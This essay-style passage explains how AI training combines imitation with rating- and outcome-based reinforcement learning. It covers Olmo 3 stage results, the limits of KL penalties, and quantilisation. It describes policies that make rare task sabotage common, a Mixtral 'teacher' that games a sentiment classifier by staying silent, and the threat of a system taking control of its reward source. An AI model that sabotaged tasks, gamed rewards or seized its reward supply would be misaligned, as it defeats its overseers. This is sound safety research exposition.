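Prediction training also offers a remedy. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Developers could likewise add training text about AI assistants that have no past and are comfortable saying so. Such characters are rare in fiction, so a predictor has little to draw on unless someone writes them. As in Tice and colleagues' experiment with stories about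 well-behaved AI, the model would still imitate its training text, but the text would contain a more suitable character.

### The missing comparison

To find out which target leads a model to invent personal details, researchers could ask one model the same personal questions after each stage of training (pretraining, fine-tuning, training on ratings and reinforcement learning on tasks). They would need many samples from each stage, some from conversations that ask directly about the speaker and others from conversations that invite a shared experience. They would also need to test the base model in the same chat format as the later versions, with and without a statement that the speaker is an AI.

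None of the studies described here does this. Diep comes closest, by comparing reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same families. With the professional personas, Qwen's reasoning model disclosed that it was an AI in 24 per cent of answers, 48 percentage points below its ordinary counterpart. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, also disclosed this much less often than DeepSeek-V3, though the paper gives the difference as 40 points in one place and 56 in another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, also a reasoning model, disclosed this in about 70 per cent of answers.

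Reasoning training therefore doesn't always reduce disclosure. Diep thinks it strengthens whatever priorities a model already has, and the permission sentence had an especially large effect on the Qwen and DeepSeek reasoning models. But the two models in each pair had different later training, so neither is simply an earlier version of the other. These pairs also aren't evidence of how often the base model would have invented a past before anyone trained it as an assistant.

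## How the two targets are combined and compared

Developers usually train a model to imitate before they train it on scores. The model first learns to predict text, then learns from example answers, and then starts reinforcement learning. This order is practical because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces, and training on example answers makes useful replies common enough to score.

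### Where ratings fit in

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers rarely run the RLHF sequence only once, because they keep updating their preference data, reward models and safety policies. They also have to decide where to put outcome rewards.

NVIDIA's model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained first on many kinds of task with checkable results, then on software engineering, and finally through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to improve how it followed instructions and interacted with users. *Rufus-Air* (2026) also puts RLHF last, arguing that a learned reward is especially easy to exploit and that this order shortens the time a model spends training against it. The drawback is that no later stage can correct a bad habit that RLHF introduces.

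The RLHF stage may involve no new human ratings. Rufus-Air's developers took prompts from a public preference dataset but ignored its human preference labels during reinforcement learning, and instead used an existing open reward model to score every answer. The model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trained on data that included two public collections of human preferences. Its reward model was a large Qwen model that reasoned about the strengths and weaknesses of two replies before scoring them.

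### What each stage added to Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports test scores after each stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, text prediction took about 47 of the 56 days of training. The model then learned from about 2.25 million example answers, mostly written by other AI models. DPO on 200,000 pairs of answers came next, followed by reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.

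| Test | After example answers | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Chat, scored by an AI judge (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

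General knowledge hardly changed after fine-tuning, which suggests that most of it came from the earlier stages. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's ability to follow precise instructions that a program can check. The chat score, the closest of these measures to approval, rose by 9.5 points with DPO, then fell back to its starting level during the longer reinforcement learning.

In the last stage of Olmo 3's training, another language model scored the answers to general chat prompts, so the reward wasn't purely outcome-based. The DPO preferences favoured a large Qwen model's answers over a small one's and didn't come from people. Olmo 3 therefore shows what the methods can do with automatic signals, but provides little evidence about human approval.

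### Comparisons that used human ratings

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, compared imitation with preference modelling at different model sizes. Models trained on ranked answers recognised good answers much better than models trained only to imitate good ones, and they often improved more with size. The two methods performed about equally well when the data only separated good answers from bad, without degrees of quality. The comparison tested how well models judge answers, so it doesn't show which method produces better writing.

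According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, people preferred the written answers of the 2022 InstructGPT models, which were trained with human feedback, to those of much larger base models. That result combines the effects of example answers and ratings, but human judges also preferred the RLHF versions to versions trained only on example answers. Because RLHF started from a model already fine-tuned on example answers, this comparison shows that ratings can add to the benefit of examples, but not that ratings can replace them.

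Swamy and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning helps, using human preferences between summaries. They trained one set of models with DPO directly on the human comparisons. For the other set, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries for each prompt, and then ran DPO on the best and worst. The second method's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, although it used no additional human judgements.

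Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so more data alone did not explain the difference. A reward model much smaller than the summarising model picked out good summaries about as well as a larger reward model did, which supports the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

Swamy and colleagues then changed the task to remove that advantage. The second method improved the win rate by about one point at most when the summaries were only two words long, and not at all when the score measured word overlap with a particular human summary. To score summaries by that overlap, a model must have learned the human summary, and it could then simply output that summary.

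The experiment compares two ways of using preferences, so it doesn't directly compare demonstrations with ratings. It does suggest that ratings should be most useful when people can recognise a good answer much more easily than they can write one. GPT-4o replaced the human raters for the two-word summaries, and a formula replaced them for the overlap test.

### Comparisons that used automatic scores

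One Olmo 3 experiment used the same answers for both imitation and preference training. Both started from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, which averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model lowered the average to 64.5, with losses on all ten tests. Using DPO to train the model to prefer those answers over worse ones from a smaller Qwen model raised the average to 72.9, with gains on seven tests and losses on three.

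The large Qwen model was clearly the stronger model, averaging 83.2 on these tests, but Ettinger and colleagues suspect that its answers were worse than the examples their model had already learned from. Imitation copies everything about an answer, including its weaknesses, whereas DPO learns from how the answer differs from a worse one. The result is good evidence for the value of contrasting answers but not for the value of approval, since nobody had judged which answer in each pair was better.

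They also tried combinations of training stages on the 7-billion-parameter model. The average score was 70.1 after fine-tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

Researchers can also compare the methods by giving imitation more training time. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compared two versions of a model. One went through its example answers about three times and then trained on tasks with checkable results. The other trained only on the examples, going through them about five times, until it stopped improving. The first version matched or beat the second in every area tested, so more passes through the same examples evidently did not make up for the lack of outcome rewards.

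What a model learns from outcome reward can also carry over to other tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five versions of one model, each trained by reinforcement learning on a different dataset. Training on single requests raised a score for longer conversations by 8.3 points. Training on questions about PDF documents raised a score for automation tasks by 8.0 points, although it used none of the software tools that such tasks normally involve.

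These experiments didn't include versions fine-tuned on the same tasks, so they don't show that imitation would have generalised less well. Chu's navigation test made that comparison and reinforcement learning did better, but the task had checkable answers. Neither that test nor Shenfeld's work on forgetting shows that training on human approval generalises better than training on human demonstrations.

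### How much safety a KL penalty buys

The KL penalty combines the two targets in a single training stage by keeping a policy trained for high ratings close to an imitator. If the imitator behaves safely, one might hope that the policy will too.

Suppose an imitator sabotages its task once in a million attempts. A policy that always sabotages the task has a KL divergence from the imitator of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. A policy that sabotages it only sometimes has a much smaller divergence.

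| How often the policy sabotages the task | KL divergence from the imitator (nats) |
|---|---|
| Once in a million attempts | 0 |
| 1% of attempts | 0.08 |
| 10% of attempts | 1.06 |
| 50% of attempts | 6.21 |
| Always | 13.8 |

A policy can therefore make sabotage 10,000 times as common while diverging from the imitator by less than a tenth of a nat. The table's figures apply to a policy that otherwise behaves like the imitator.

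Over a long task, even the full 13.8 nats may fit within the limit. A limit of 0.01 nats per token, for example, adds up to 20 nats over 2,000 tokens. The policy can use most of this total on the few tokens that start the sabotage. Once those tokens are in the text, the imitator may also predict that the sabotage will continue, so continuing it takes few additional nats.

A penalty without a fixed limit has the same weakness. With β at 0.1, the penalty for always sabotaging the task is 1.38 points of reward. If sabotage earns 2 points more than anything else, the optimal policy sabotages the task 99.8 per cent of the time. Even if the imitator did so only once in a billion attempts, the optimal policy would do so about a third of the time. In the terms of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, a high enough score outweighs the low prior probability that the imitator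 gives to sabotage.

The penalty does prevent anything to which the imitator gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues show that some other measures of distance are worse. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Raising a disaster's probability from zero to 5 per cent can increase this distance by only 0.05. A limit on total variation distance can therefore permit disasters that the reference policy would never cause.

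### Why an imperfect imitator is a weak reference

The imitator may also give some probability to things the person would never do. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to one such act, sabotaging the task, and otherwise predicts perfectly. The error would barely raise its prediction loss. A policy that always sabotages the task is then infinitely far from the person but 13.8 nats from the imitator, and developers can measure only the distance from the imitator.

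Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal predictor that favours short programs, like the one in Christiano's 2016 objection, would have this problem. For any program that describes the person well, there is another that behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs, then does whatever earns the most reward. No amount of data from before that event can distinguish the two.

The second program is longer because it has to specify the event, the reward and how to search for a good plan. If this takes 20 extra bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. When the event occurs, the policy can switch to maximising reward for a one-time penalty of about 13.9 nats, however long the task continues.

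More data about the person helps very slowly. As the record grows, the simplest event that has never occurred in it needs a longer description, so the second program gets longer and loses weight. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

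This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument that pure imitation is probably safe. In this example, sampling from the imitator would produce the dangerous behaviour about one time in a million. Reinforcement learning is dangerous because it makes rare behaviour common if that behaviour earns a high reward. Whether the behaviour is harmful depends on the reward, and Cohen and colleagues assume that nearly maximal reward would require something unsafe, such as taking control of whatever supplies the reward.

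### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. A trained policy played a teacher, and Mixtral's base model played the student. The teacher's reward depended on how positive an automatic sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The base model was also the imitator that the policy had to stay close to.

The researchers first tried the usual per-token penalty but had trouble setting its size. Either the policy found a high reward that outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning. They therefore gave the policy a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

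The policy learned to give empty replies as the teacher. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy used much of it early on to establish this pattern, and continuing the pattern used very little more. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges. With a budget of 10 nats, it used almost all of it on the same pattern but could not ensure that every reply was empty.

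A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy's distance from the base model understated its distance from human behaviour. When they made the conversations longer but kept the total budget fixed, silence was at least as common, although the average divergence per token was lower. They advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than the per-token average.

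GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the base model's teaching to that of the 20-nat policy 88.7 per cent of the time, and to that of the 10-nat policy 84.7 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that a KL limit can permit simple behaviour that would be rare in people. It doesn't test the theory's more alarming claim that such a policy would discover a way to take control. It also doesn't show how human raters would have responded to a silent teacher, because the reward was an automatic score.

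### Responses since 2024

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models had a KL penalty. Olmo 3, a later model, has none in its reinforcement learning stage, and Ettinger and colleagues describe leaving it out as common practice. They found that this did not cause over-optimisation or make training unstable. Their finding is reassuring about rewards that a program can check, but it doesn't show that a model without the penalty would stay safe if its reward favoured something harmful.

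Developers can also change the rewards. When Olmo 3 trained only on following precise instructions, its chat score fell as its instruction score rose. Training on a mixture of tasks, including chat scored by an AI judge, prevented this, though a mixture protects only the qualities that some part of the reward measures. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) also reports less reward hacking when a model trains on all its tasks at once instead of in separate stages.

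Another approach is to make the reward model harder to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared its reward model with an ordinary one under best-of-n sampling. As sampling moved further from the original model, the ordinary reward model became a worse guide to quality, while the new model's scores stayed consistent with those of the reward model used as the standard. This makes a high score less likely to be undeserved, which weakens one premise of Cohen and colleagues' argument, but their theorem would still apply to any remaining errors.

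Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator that asks the demonstrator for help as the reference instead. If that imitator's guarantee holds, a policy within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and can't do anything the demonstrator would never do.

Even if someone built a practical version, it wouldn't solve the problem in the table. If the real person would sabotage the task once in a million attempts, a policy within 13.8 nats of that person could still sabotage it every time.

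### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter way to limit how far a system departs from an imitator. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with the example of an agent that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantiliser, chooses at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best one.

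Suppose the imitator predicts what a human trader would do. The quantiliser ranks the possible trades by expected profit and keeps the top trades whose combined probability under the imitator is q. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by the imitator's probabilities. If q is 0.01, the quantiliser behaves as the imitator would in the 1 per cent of cases with the highest expected profit.

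No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the imitator:

Q(a) ≤ π_ref(a) / q

Here Q is the quantiliser's policy and π_ref is the imitator's. If h(a) is the harm an action causes, and is never negative, multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_ref(a) h(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the imitator's. If q is 0.01, a crash that the imitator would cause once in a million trades has a probability of at most one in 10,000 per trade under the quantiliser. This limit holds however badly the system estimates profit, and even if the most profitable trades are the most dangerous.

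A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection than quantilisation. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln(100), or 4.6 nats, from the imitator. Another policy allowed the same divergence could cause the one-in-a-million crash about 38 per cent of the time. KL divergence averages over actions, so a policy can make one rare action far more likely if it leaves the others nearly unchanged. Quantilisation limits the increase for each action separately.

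Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. A reply can't be chosen unless it appears among the n samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times its probability in a single sample. In the business-plan example, 10 per cent of replies invent evidence. Choosing the best of four samples can raise that to at most 40 per cent, and the actual figure was 34 per cent.

The same limit applies to good ideas. If the imitator proposes the new pricing scheme once in a thousand replies, the quantiliser with q at 0.01 proposes it at most 10 per cent of the time. A smaller q would allow it more often but weaken the protection against rare disasters.

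Quantilisation can keep rare disasters fairly rare, but its bound offers no protection against common human faults that score well. If the imitator does something harmful in 1 per cent of cases, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 might do it every time. In the business-plan example, raters who like good news give the highest score to invented evidence, so a quantiliser with q at 0.1 would always invent it.

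Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If each of 10,000 independent trades has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a crash, the chance of at least one crash is about 63 per cent. Quantilising each step of a plan separately is worse, because the factors multiply. With q at 0.01, each step can make an action up to 100 times as likely as under the imitator, so a three-step sequence could be a million times as likely, and a one-in-a-million disaster could become certain. Quantilising whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but the system then has to choose from complete plans that the imitator might have produced.
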